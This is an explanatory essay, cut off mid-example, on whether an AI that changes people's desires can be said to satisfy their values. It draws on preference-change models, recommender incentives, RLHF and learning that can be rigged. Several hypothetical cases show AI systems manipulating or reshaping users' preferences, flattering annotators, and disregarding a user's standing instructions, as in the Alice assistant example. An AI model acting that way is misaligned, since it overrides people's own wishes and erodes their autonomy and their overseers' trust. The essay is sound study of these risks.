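# Whether an AI That Reshapes Human Desires Can Be Said to Satisfy Human Values

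## The question and the distinctions it needs

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values. One prominent approach defines those values by people's preferences, so that an aligned system maximises the satisfaction of somebody's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a paper critical of the approach, describes it this way. The definition doesn't specify how the preferences come to be satisfied. When the world doesn't match a person's preference, a capable enough system could change the world to suit the preference, or change the person to prefer the world as it is. The question is whether changing the person still counts as satisfying human values.

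In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a machine that is enormously good at achieving its goals and takes them literally, and they ask what it would do if its builders gave it different moral theories to carry out. A machine told to minimise suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly. A machine told to maximise desire satisfaction could either build and maintain a planet-wide utopia that caters to people's current desires, or rewire human brains so that people have everything they desire while "lying quietly on the ground". Muehlhauser and Helm think the rewiring would likely score higher on desire satisfaction.

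They give two reasons why the machine does better to rewrite people's desires than to satisfy them. First, a single person's preferences are often incoherent, since people choose differently between the same options depending on how someone describes them. No world can satisfy preferences that contradict each other. Second, people's desires conflict with one another. If two candidates want the same office, any outcome disappoints at least one of them, but if the machine made them want to lie on the ground instead, both could be satisfied. Both reasons would hold even if building a utopia took no resources, because they limit how well any world can satisfy the desires people have now. Rewriting desires has the further advantage of using fewer resources.

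Neither reason is sinister in itself. The philosopher Alexandra Zinke uses much the same considerations to defend changing people's preferences. Her paper *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes a couple who can afford only one honeymoon, though one wants the sea and the other the mountains. A friend who changes one partner's preference to match the other's seems to do the couple a favour. So the features of human desire that make rewiring advantageous for the machine sometimes also make a change of desire welcome, and an objection to the machine has to rest on something else.

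Muehlhauser and Helm take the worry from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) asks what values to give an AI far more intelligent than any human, and describes two ways of giving it ours. If people value scientific progress, peace and justice, the builders could make an AI that values the fulfilment of human values, whatever those are, or one that values science, peace and justice directly. Chalmers gives the danger of each a single sentence. The first might be an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values", which he says we need to avoid. He worries that the second might end up competing with us for the things we value.

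### Fixed and floating readings

Chalmers's two ways of building an AI suggest two readings of "satisfy human values". On the fixed reading, it means bringing about the things people value now. On the floating reading, it means ensuring that people get whatever they value at the time, even if their values have changed.

Philosophers call this an ambiguity between *de re* and *de dicto* readings. Someone who wants to live next door to the mayor may want to live beside a particular woman who happens to be mayor (*de re*) or beside whoever holds the office (*de dicto*). If any mayor will do, they could satisfy the want by moving next door to the mayor or by getting their present neighbour elected. The LessWrong discussion *On my AI fable and the importance of de re de dicto* raises this ambiguity as a problem for robots that learn what humans want.

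Moral philosophers have faced a closely related question in preference utilitarianism, the view that what is intrinsically valuable depends on people's preferences. In Rabinowicz and Österberg's *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), Österberg holds that the value lies in our preferences being satisfied, while Rabinowicz holds that it lies in the things we prefer. Van Roojen (1996), reviewing the paper, points out that the two versions give different advice about hypothetical situations in which people's preferences differ from their actual ones. Österberg's version recommends giving people what they would want in that situation, while Rabinowicz's recommends what our actual preferences favor.

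Rabinowicz's own example, which McNaughton and Garrard (1996) quote in another review, is the survival of the rain forests. If we prefer that they survive even if we stop caring about them, then on his version their survival would still be valuable after we stopped caring, although it would satisfy nobody. McNaughton and Garrard compare this to an argument philosophers make about colour. If human eyes as they actually are determine what counts as green, then grass would stay green even if everyone's eyes changed. In the same way, our actual preferences would determine what is valuable.

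Tying value to people's actual preferences resists the rewiring machine, but valuing the objects of desire instead of satisfactions is not enough to do so. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, compares the view that a person's good is the thing desired with the view that it is the combination of the desire and the thing. He argues that the two views differ over what is good for the person and why, yet may agree entirely about how well off anyone is. If we judge a future by what the people in it desire, the rewired people count as fully well off on either view. Van Roojen also allows for a theory that values the objects of desire without tying them to the desires people actually have.

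So rewiring passes on the floating reading, because the rewired people get everything they then want. It fails on the fixed reading, because people today want friends, work, children and many other things that lying on the ground does not provide. The fixed reading still allows some changes to a person, because people also have desires about their own desires. Muehlhauser and Helm describe Mary, who wants cake and wishes that she did not. A machine that removed her craving would give her something she already wants.

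The fixed reading has drawbacks. McNaughton and Garrard deny that Rabinowicz's version is a form of utilitarianism, since what it counts as good need not be good for anybody. An AI built on the fixed reading would also keep protecting the forests after the population had sincerely, and for good reasons, come to want something else. This is lock-in, which means holding people to the desires they had at one moment and disregarding later, legitimate changes of mind. Muehlhauser and Helm favour theories based on what people would want under better conditions, partly to avoid freezing moral progress in this way. Lock-in also occurs in formal models of AI training.

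### Desires, preferences and values

A desire is, roughly, the attitude of wanting some state of affairs to hold. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in the merely behavioural sense of being disposed to act to get it from wanting it in the sense of being genuinely attracted to it. The rewiring case is hard only if the new desires are of the second kind, because someone who felt compelled to lie down but saw no appeal in it would clearly be a victim.

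Preferences are comparative, since a person prefers one thing to another. Many writers, including Zinke, use "preference" and "desire" interchangeably, and the distinction matters little here. "Value" is harder to define. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) gives the usual intuition that values are what people really care about, while preferences depend on how people currently understand their options, and goals are often strategies for pursuing a value. For example, someone who values an old friendship might prefer to meet the friend at a quiet restaurant.

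Much of the alignment literature doesn't specify which it means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed highly cited papers on value alignment, and so few defined human values that the researchers had to add a question about whether a paper did so. Chalmers groups goals, desires and preferences under "values", and says he is construing the word very broadly.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes more finely between short-term wants, goals that serve as means, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, and the question is complicated because a change in one may serve another. If a person values their health and an assistant gets them to enjoy vegetables, the assistant has altered a want and arguably satisfied a value. This defence does not apply to Muehlhauser and Helm's machine, which rewrites whatever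 stands in the way, in any layer.

### What satisfaction is, and what reshaping is not

*Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh 2023) defends the standard view that a desire is satisfied if and only if what is desired is the case. Zinke adds that the person need not know about it or feel anything. This is objective satisfaction. Felt satisfaction is when the person believes or feels that they have what they want. A parent who wants a distant child to be safe has objective satisfaction if the child is safe, even while lying awake with worry.

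Philosophers disagree about how much objective and subjective desire satisfaction each matter to a good life. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, asks whether a person benefits from a satisfied desire only if they know or believe it has been satisfied. Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, identifies pleasure with the subjective satisfaction of desire. Muehlhauser and Helm specify that their machine maximises objective satisfaction. But the people affected would have both kinds, so choosing between them does not settle the case.

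The same distinction separates changing people from deceiving them. In Robert Nozick's thought experiment, an experience machine gives a person a convincing simulation of whatever they already want, and so felt satisfaction without the objective kind. Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, describes a counterpart in which minor neurosurgery causes a person to desire everything that actually happens. The person then returns to the real world with no false beliefs about it, and their new desires are objectively satisfied. A ban on lying would therefore stop an AI from building the first machine but not the second. In practice, a system might well do both by using false claims to bring about new desires.

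An AI may also tamper with its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. Muehlhauser and Helm note in a footnote that an agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward may take control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. Such an agent could leave everybody's desires unchanged, and its high score would measure nothing, whereas the rewiring machine's score is accurate because people do have what they want. The two cases are harder to distinguish when the reward consists of a person's own ratings, since the person is then part of the mechanism.

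Reshaping means changing what a person wants because the change raises the system's score on its own objective. No person or system has to intend this, since a training process that favours whatever scored well can produce the behaviour. Influence is broader and covers any difference, good or bad, between how a person's desires develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. A music service that introduces someone to jazz influences their desires, and it reshapes those desires if it steers the person towards jazz because jazz listeners are easier to please. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes an incentive of this kind in recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see next. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, likewise distinguish preference change from permissible preference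 change and from outright manipulation.

### Scoring the two worlds

A reward function assigns a number to each step of a system's activity, based on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. The planning horizon is the number of steps over which the system adds up its rewards. Training aims to produce a policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon, so a long horizon can make it worthwhile to accept a low reward now for higher ones later.

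The usual set-up has one reward function that never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward function vary with the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. In the paper's example, an AI can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he were to start believing them. But if he did start believing them, he would want always to see them, even if he were to stop believing later. No policy is best by both standards, so "maximise Bob's reward" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which of these two reward functions to use.

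The rewiring case has the same structure. The invented numbers below show how well each world satisfies each set of desires, out of ten.

| Desires used for scoring (invented figures) | World built to order | Lying on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Original desires | 8 | 1 |
| Rewired desires | 2 | 10 |

The built world scores 8 rather than 10 by the original desires because those desires are partly incoherent and partly in conflict. The machine should build if we judge by the top row and rewire if we judge by the bottom row. The fixed reading scores both worlds by the top row. The floating reading scores each world by the desires of the people who would live in it, so it compares the 8 at top left with the 10 at bottom right, and rewiring scores higher.

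That comparison assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same thing before and after the surgery. Muehlhauser and Helm list comparing satisfaction between different people as one of the difficulties for machines of this sort, and comparing a person with their rewired self may be no easier.

It isn't obvious that the top row should decide, even though the bottom row exists only because the machine created it. Suppose the top row holds a heavy smoker's desires and the bottom row the same person's desires after treatment, with a life of cigarettes in the left column and a life without them in the right. The figures could stay the same, but many people would now trust the bottom row. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob when they note that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence look desirable. The four numbers don't show how the second set of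 desires came about, or whether the person had any say in it.

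## Why an objective based on satisfaction rewards changing the person

If a system's score depends on how well the world matches a person's desires, and its actions can change those desires, then changing them is one way to raise the score. The objective creates this option even if nobody designs it. Whether it beats the alternatives depends on how long the system can benefit from the change and on whose desires determine the score. Carroll and colleagues' model of Bob and his conspiracy theories can be used to work this out.

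### A decision process with a changeable person

The usual model of step-by-step decision-making in machine learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which has five parts:

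- a set S of states of the outside world;
- a set Θ of cognitive states the person can be in, each written θ (theta);
- a set A of actions open to the system;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) for each θ.

The new element is that θ appears in the transition rule. The system's actions can move the person as well as the world.

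A cognitive state, θ, covers anything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The category is this broad because the paper treats a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from their feedback in that state, and existing techniques mix up wants with hunger, bias and ignorance. The paper acknowledges that someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten has not obviously changed their preferences. A result about changes in θ is therefore a result about desires only when desires are the part of θ that changes.

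Each reward function also covers steps that the person would live through in some other state of mind. That is how Bob, as he is now, can object to the AI showing him conspiracy theories at a time when he would enjoy them. His two reward functions assign these values to a single step:

| Who scores the step | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
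| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Bob is in the influenced state at the next step whenever the AI shows him the material, and in the natural state whenever it does nothing.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R(s, a, s′; θ) over the horizon, using that same θ to score every step. A process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. A θ is reachable if some policy gives the person a chance of entering that state. Bob's process is normatively ambiguous because his two reward functions have opposite optimal policies.

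Carroll and colleagues argue that treating Bob's state of mind as part of the state of the world either leaves the ambiguity unresolved or resolves it without justification. The state would then be the pair (s, θ), and a single reward function could depend on both. The obvious way to write that function is to score each step using the θ at that step, but this is only one of several contestable choices. Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process whose states include the history so far, but this result doesn't help in choosing the rule.

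### Real-time and final evaluation

Real-time evaluation scores each event by the desires the person has at that moment. Final evaluation scores every event by the desires the person has at the end. For a horizon of n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1, the totals are:

Real-time evaluation: U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Final evaluation: U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₙ)

The two formulas differ only in the subscript on θ, where initial evaluation would use θ₀. Both are versions of the floating reading, since the system's behaviour helps determine which θ is used for scoring. There is a case for each, because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of that moment, and people often judge a stretch of their lives better once it is over.

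Suppose Bob starts in the natural state and the AI maximises real-time reward. If it shows him a conspiracy theory at the first step, natural Bob scores that step at −100. He is then in the influenced state, so he scores every later showing at 100. If the AI does nothing throughout, natural Bob scores each step at 10. The totals are as follows.

| Horizon | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
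| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

Over n steps, doing nothing earns 10n and always showing earns 100(n − 2), so influencing Bob earns more whenever n is greater than two. Delaying the change only loses some of the later gains. An AI that plans three steps ahead therefore starts turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist immediately, against his wishes at the time. Its high total is accurate, because for most of the period Bob gets what he then wants.

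Final evaluation removes even that short period of protection. Suppose the horizon is one step. If the AI shows Bob the material, he ends the step in the influenced state and scores the act that changed him at 100. If it does nothing, he ends in the natural state and scores the step at 10. Natural Bob would score the manipulation at −100, but that score isn't counted because only Bob's final state is used to evaluate the steps. Over n steps, the total is 100n with manipulation and 10n without it, so manipulation scores higher at every horizon. Carroll and colleagues describe final evaluation as even more of a "carte blanche" for influence than real-time evaluation.

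In another, less exotic story, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained to promote her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though the Alice who gave the instruction might find the outcome horrifying.

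Both stories involve influencing somebody's opinions, but a system can also change desires without communicating anything. In an example based on the cooking game Overcooked, a person and a robot make soup together. The person cares about both the score and which job they do, and doing a job makes them like it more. Each onion they put in a pot moves them halfway towards caring only about onions, and each plate of soup they deliver moves them halfway towards caring only about plates. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so somebody who loves adding onions can do their favourite job three times as often as somebody who loves delivering plates.

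When the robot is paired with a person who cares only about plates, it has an incentive under real-time or final evaluation to block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions instead. The robot loses nothing by doing this, because speed doesn't count in this version of the game. The person does the job the robot has left open and comes to like it, though nobody lies to them or tries to persuade them.

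### Influence without any wish to influence

To say that a system changed somebody, one has to say compared with what. Carroll and colleagues compare with an inaction baseline, which is the way the person's reward function would develop if the system did nothing at every step. Chance may play a part in that development, so the baseline is a probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that the person might pass through. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

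P(θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ | inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. Designers can then leave the person alone only by accepting a lower score on that objective. If at least one optimal policy left the person alone, they could use it without lowering the score.

It isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing, since a recommender normally has to show something. In one example, the paper counts serving ordinary news as inaction, and admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran use a reference policy as their baseline, which may correspond to minimal intervention in some contexts but need not. The choice of baseline can change whether a news feed counts as influencing its readers. Almost any feed does compared with a blank screen, but perhaps only some do compared with an ordinary front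 page. Any baseline also measures only difference, not whether the person is better off, because a person left alone may drift into desires they would have been better off without.

The definition also does not refer to what the system wants, plans or represents. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards only randomness, so the best policy picks its actions by chance. This objective is unrelated to anyone's desires, but if random behaviour happens to alter how the person develops, it still creates an influence incentive in their sense, because optimising it successfully changes the person.

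Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier defined a narrower kind of incentive, which exists only if the agent could get a different score by setting the person's reward functions directly. The randomness objective creates no such incentive, because its score does not depend on the person's reward functions. Real-time evaluation does create one in Bob's case. The narrower definition comes closer to reshaping, where the change in the person itself raises the score, while the broader one also includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are generally harmless.

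A system can reshape users' desires without intending to. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many of these systems, makes behaviour more likely when reward has followed it, and the reward depends partly on how the user changes. If a pattern of behaviour makes users easier to please, and the later rewards reach the training process, the pattern gets stronger, whether or not the system represents the user's desires. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and so shows more and more short, fast, highly stimulating content. Over time this may shorten its users' attention spans and make them less interested in anything long.

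### Why a long enough horizon makes influence pay

The threshold of three steps depends on Bob's particular numbers, but the pattern is more general, and Carroll and colleagues prove it for a class of simple processes in which nothing happens by chance. The person has two possible reward functions, an original one (θ₀) and a changed one (θ*). They change only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular world state that it can reach, and they never change back. Bob falls outside this class because he reverts when the AI does nothing, though much the same arithmetic applies to him.

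Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited future, from following policy π with the world starting in state s and the person in state θ. Let s₀ be the initial world state and s* the world state immediately after the influence action. Theorem 1 then runs as follows. If there is a policy π and some positive number ε such that

r̄(π, s*, θ*) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

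where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the person, then real-time evaluation creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

Suppose a system could keep a person more satisfied per step, on average, by changing them than any system could without changing them. Then the best policy for a system that plans far enough ahead is to change the person.

The proof constructs a policy that goes to the place where influence is possible, takes the influence action, and from then on satisfies the changed person at least as well as π does. Getting there and making the change takes a fixed number of steps, so any satisfaction lost in the process is also fixed. The advantage afterwards averages more than ε per step, so the total gain grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. Once the horizon is long enough for this gain to exceed the loss, no policy that leaves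 the person alone can be optimal.

A strong objection from the original person therefore gives no lasting protection. Suppose natural Bob hated becoming a conspiracy theorist so much that he scored the first showing at −1,000,000 instead of −100. The threshold would rise from 3 steps to 11,113, or about three years for a system that makes ten recommendations a day to the same user.

A defender of real-time evaluation can reply that these scores are wrong for Bob. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is terrible for him, natural Bob's objection should grow with the horizon until it outweighs all the later satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues answer that this amounts to strategic voting. Natural Bob would be setting his score to counter influenced Bob's, influenced Bob could do the same, and the two would raise their scores forever. This answer is less convincing if natural Bob sincerely minds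 each additional year as a conspiracy theorist, because then his score isn't tactical. But influenced Bob could mind each additional year without his theories just as sincerely, and adding their scores would still not show whose preference should count.

The theorem's condition is not hard to meet. Muehlhauser and Helm's machine meets it if people who want only to lie on the ground are easier to satisfy, step after step, than people who keep their original desires. A teacher who gives a bored child a lasting love of books may also meet it. The theorem therefore does not show that the influence is bad.

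Real-time evaluation can even favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In another of the paper's examples, the original self scores inaction at 5 and the influence action at 0, while the changed self scores inaction at 25 and the influence action at 20. Each self would rather the system did nothing, so the process isn't normatively ambiguous. But the changed self gives higher scores to everything, and the system can get those scores only by keeping the person changed. Over ten steps, inaction scores 50 in total, while influencing the person at every step but the last scores 185.

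One could defend this result by arguing that a person whose life scores 20 is better off than one whose life scores 5, whatever either thinks of the intervention. That defence requires scores from different states of mind to be comparable, which real-time evaluation assumes when it adds them together. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident that the scores are comparable using existing methods of learning rewards. Carroll and colleagues would respect the person's autonomy where all of the person's selves agree.

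### Why a short horizon is no cure

Theorem 1 makes myopic systems, which look only one step ahead, seem appealing. Some researchers had recommended them, while others had found examples in which a myopic system still has an influence incentive. YouTube explored longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of the horizon.

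Shortening the training horizon rules out some kinds of influence altogether, because a system cannot learn a ten-step manipulation if its training covers only nine steps. It also leaves less time for the reward gained from influence to outweigh the initial loss. A real-time system can change Bob in a single step, but with a horizon of one or two steps it has no incentive to. But a short horizon also leaves out any negative effects of influence that appear later.

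In the paper's example, a recommender offers the user either ordinary news or clickbait at each step. Clickbait earns more immediate reward, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and a disillusioned user gives lower rewards from then on. A system that optimizes only one step ahead serves clickbait to any user who still trusts it, because it doesn't count the later loss. With a longer horizon, the loss counts and news earns more in total, except at the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. (A system that replans at every step with the same horizon never reaches a last step, so it recommends news throughout.) The disillusionment is influence but not reshaping, since it lowers the system's score, though a myopic system still causes it.

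The incentive to influence the person also doesn't have to rise or fall steadily as the horizon grows. In one example, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step, while the influencing policy loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, as if a novelty were wearing off. With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the person. From 2 to 5 steps it can, but doing nothing earns more in total. Influence is the best policy from 6 to 15 steps, but not from 16 steps onward. In another, contrived example, whether influence is the best policy changes with every extra step, forever.

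Real systems can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds. Developers who lengthen the horizon to discourage clickbait may make it possible for the system to discover a strategy for forming addictive habits that a one-step system could never have found.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a recommender chooses each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last if that video comes next, as YouTube's did in 2016. Formally it makes one choice at a time, but the session's length depends on everything that happens after that choice, including how the user changes. Each time developers retrain the predictor on data from the latest version and deploy the result, the policy improves by that long-term measure. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, this cycle converges on the policy that long-horizon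 reinforcement learning would have found. They add that real predictions are noisy, that users and content keep changing, and that companies filter and reorder what a recommender proposes. Nobody had yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect.

### Which objectives existing training resembles

Few developers deliberately maximise either formula. Carroll and colleagues argue that developers often do something similar unintentionally, because even a training method that ignores changes in people collects its feedback from people in some particular state of mind.

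Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time evaluation. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The total over a long period therefore combines judgments from a user who may have changed along the way.

The paper matches chatbots mainly to final evaluation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method when the paper was written, people compare a language model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind people chose. The annotators judge a response after reading it, in whatever state of mind it has left them. Flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts can improve their verdict.

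This match depends on counting each token, or fragment of a word, as a step. If a step is a whole turn of conversation, the same training looks myopic, because it rewards only the next reply. The match also depends on how users give feedback. If they rated every reply and developers trained for the total rating over a conversation, the objective would resemble real-time evaluation. If they gave a single rating at the end, it would again resemble final evaluation.

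Even these matches hold only under idealised assumptions. The system must be able to infer a person's state of mind from what it observes, people in the same state must change in the same ways, and training must cover the states that users are actually in. In chatbot training, the annotators are usually not the users, so the direct incentive is to influence annotators, and the authors leave open how that carries over to everyone else. They also concede that it is a stretch to think of an annotator's preferences as shifting with every token.

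If the assumptions fail, the learned reward blends the judgements of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues expect this blend to also create incentives to influence people, because it would strike the right balance between a person's different selves only by coincidence. They argue this informally, without a proof.

In a workshop abstract, Carroll and colleagues wrote that agents trained by current techniques "will systematically attempt to shift our future preferences". They were more careful in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where they wrote that ignoring preference change may lead current techniques to "implicitly reward" such influence. The mathematics supports the later wording, because an influence incentive is a property of the best policies under an objective, and training may never find those policies. Carroll and colleagues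 treat it as an open empirical question whether the recommenders in use had discovered harmful long-term strategies of this kind.

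## How learning what people want differs from making them want it

A natural reply to these results is that designers should build a machine that doesn't know what people want and has to find out, instead of giving it a measure of satisfaction to maximise. Such a machine would seem to have no reason to change people, because they are its source of information.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out this approach as three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and repeated them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which for Russell includes requests, silences and everything people have ever written down.

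Uncertainty about what a person wants changes how a machine behaves. Quanta Magazine describes the off-switch game, in which Robbie the robot decides whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask her, and let her switch it off if she doesn't want the room. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60% chance that she wants the room, and it is then worth 30 to her on average. Asking is therefore worth 18, compared with 10 for booking the room on Robbie's best guess.

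The game doesn't let Robbie change Harriet's preferences before asking her. Suppose it could first talk her into loving expensive hotels, so that the room is worth 60 to her. If her new preferences count, doing this is worth 60, compared with 18 for asking her straight away. Robbie would still be deferential, since it would ask her afterwards and she would say yes. On the fixed reading of "human preferences", Robbie gains nothing by changing what she wants, but Russell doesn't specify in his first principle which reading to use.

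### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the idea as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. θ is set at random at the start. Only the human sees it, though both know how likely each value was, so the robot has to work out θ from what the human does.

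Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, they make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would infer from this that the human prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of about 48. If the human instead goes against this slight preference and makes one of each to show that they are nearly indifferent, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

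In this game the robot has no reason to change what the human wants, because it can't. The rule for how the world changes, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), does not include θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reward parameters as "static". In the model that Carroll and colleagues use for Bob, the system's actions can change θ as well as s. If that were possible here, the same payoffs would give the robot a reason to change θ. Somebody with θ at 0.52 gets at most 51, while somebody with θ at 1, who cares only about paperclips, gets 92.

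In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this problem the "plasticity" of human preferences. He finds it hard to explain how a change of preference could be rational, since it makes a person's future self less likely to do what their present self wants. Yet people need such changes, because newborn babies lack adult preferences. He suspects that we acquire many of our preferences by absorbing those that would explain the behaviour of the people around us, which is close to what he wants machines to do.

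Because human preferences are plastic, it is unclear whether a machine should help the person as they are in 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average over time. Carroll and colleagues found that little earlier work had tried to define precisely what a system should optimise when preferences change. Russell also warns that a machine might gradually "mold H's preferences in directions that make them easier to satisfy", where H is the human, and compares this to propaganda that makes people comply with those in power. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists removing the machine's incentive to do this as an open problem.

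According to Quanta Magazine, Russell thinks that robots could learn people's "meta-preferences", their preferences about which ways of changing preferences are acceptable. This would help if meta-preferences were harder to change than other preferences. Otherwise a machine could, in the same conversation, change both Harriet's taste in hotels and her view of how robots may influence that taste.

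### Why behaviour can't tell teaching from learning

Russell's machine can change the behaviour it learns from. Suppose a meal-planning assistant offers a household lentils more and more often, and over a year the household's acceptance rate rises from 30% to 80%. Perhaps they always liked lentils and the assistant found out. Perhaps eating lentils gave them a taste for them. Or perhaps they still don't care for lentils, but accept them because refusing brings more suggestions. The assistant's record of acceptances could be identical in all three cases, and its predictions would improve in each.

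*The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) identifies three possibilities whenever a system learns repeatedly from its own users. The system may have learned something about them, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in a way that serves its objective.

Researchers can run into this difficulty even when they influence people deliberately. Training from human feedback relies on a model of how people choose between two clips of behaviour, for example that they compare the total reward in each. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether experimenters can get people to choose as the model assumes. In one experiment, subjects saw the relevant statistic for each clip but were not told to use it. The paper acknowledges a concern that this might teach subjects more about the true reward function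 instead of changing how they express their preferences. The experimenters at least had a known reward function to check against, but there is none for the household and its lentils.

More data of the same kind won't settle the matter, so it makes sense to look at how the designers have defined the learning.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. A history, h, is the complete record of an agent's actions and observations. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each complete history. A learning process, ρ (rho), is a probability distribution over reward functions given a history, P(R | h, ρ).

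This definition is broad enough to cover an AI that writes down whichever goal is easiest to achieve and then treats what it wrote as the truth. The conditions for genuine learning come later.

The agent has a prior, ξ (xi), which gives its initial probabilities for what its environment is like. It chooses the policy π that maximises

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

The agent scores each history by the reward function it has arrived at by the end of that history. This resembles final evaluation and creates a similar opportunity, because the agent's actions help determine that reward function.

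Armstrong and colleagues define two ways in which a learning process can be free of this problem:

- A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with, on average. Formally, Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R is the same for every π, starting from any partial history hₘ. A process that fails this condition is riggable.
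- A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, μ (mu). Formally, there is a rule η (eta) such that P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ). The agent's actions can then affect what it finds out about the environment, but not what the right answer is.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language account of the paper, connects unriggability with a principle of ordinary reasoning, the conservation of expected evidence. If you think there is a 50% chance that a hidden coin shows heads, you can't expect looking at it to make you more confident of heads. You will become certain one way or the other, but your confidence in heads, averaged over the two possible outcomes, is still 50%. If you set the coin to heads before you look, you know in advance what you will "learn".

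### A child asks about a career

The paper's main example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child decides only which parent to ask, then adopts that parent's answer as their goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child with the banker reward function gets a reward of 10, and a child with the doctor reward function gets 1. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

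| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

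If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and asking either of them reveals it. The child can expect 5.5 whichever parent they ask.

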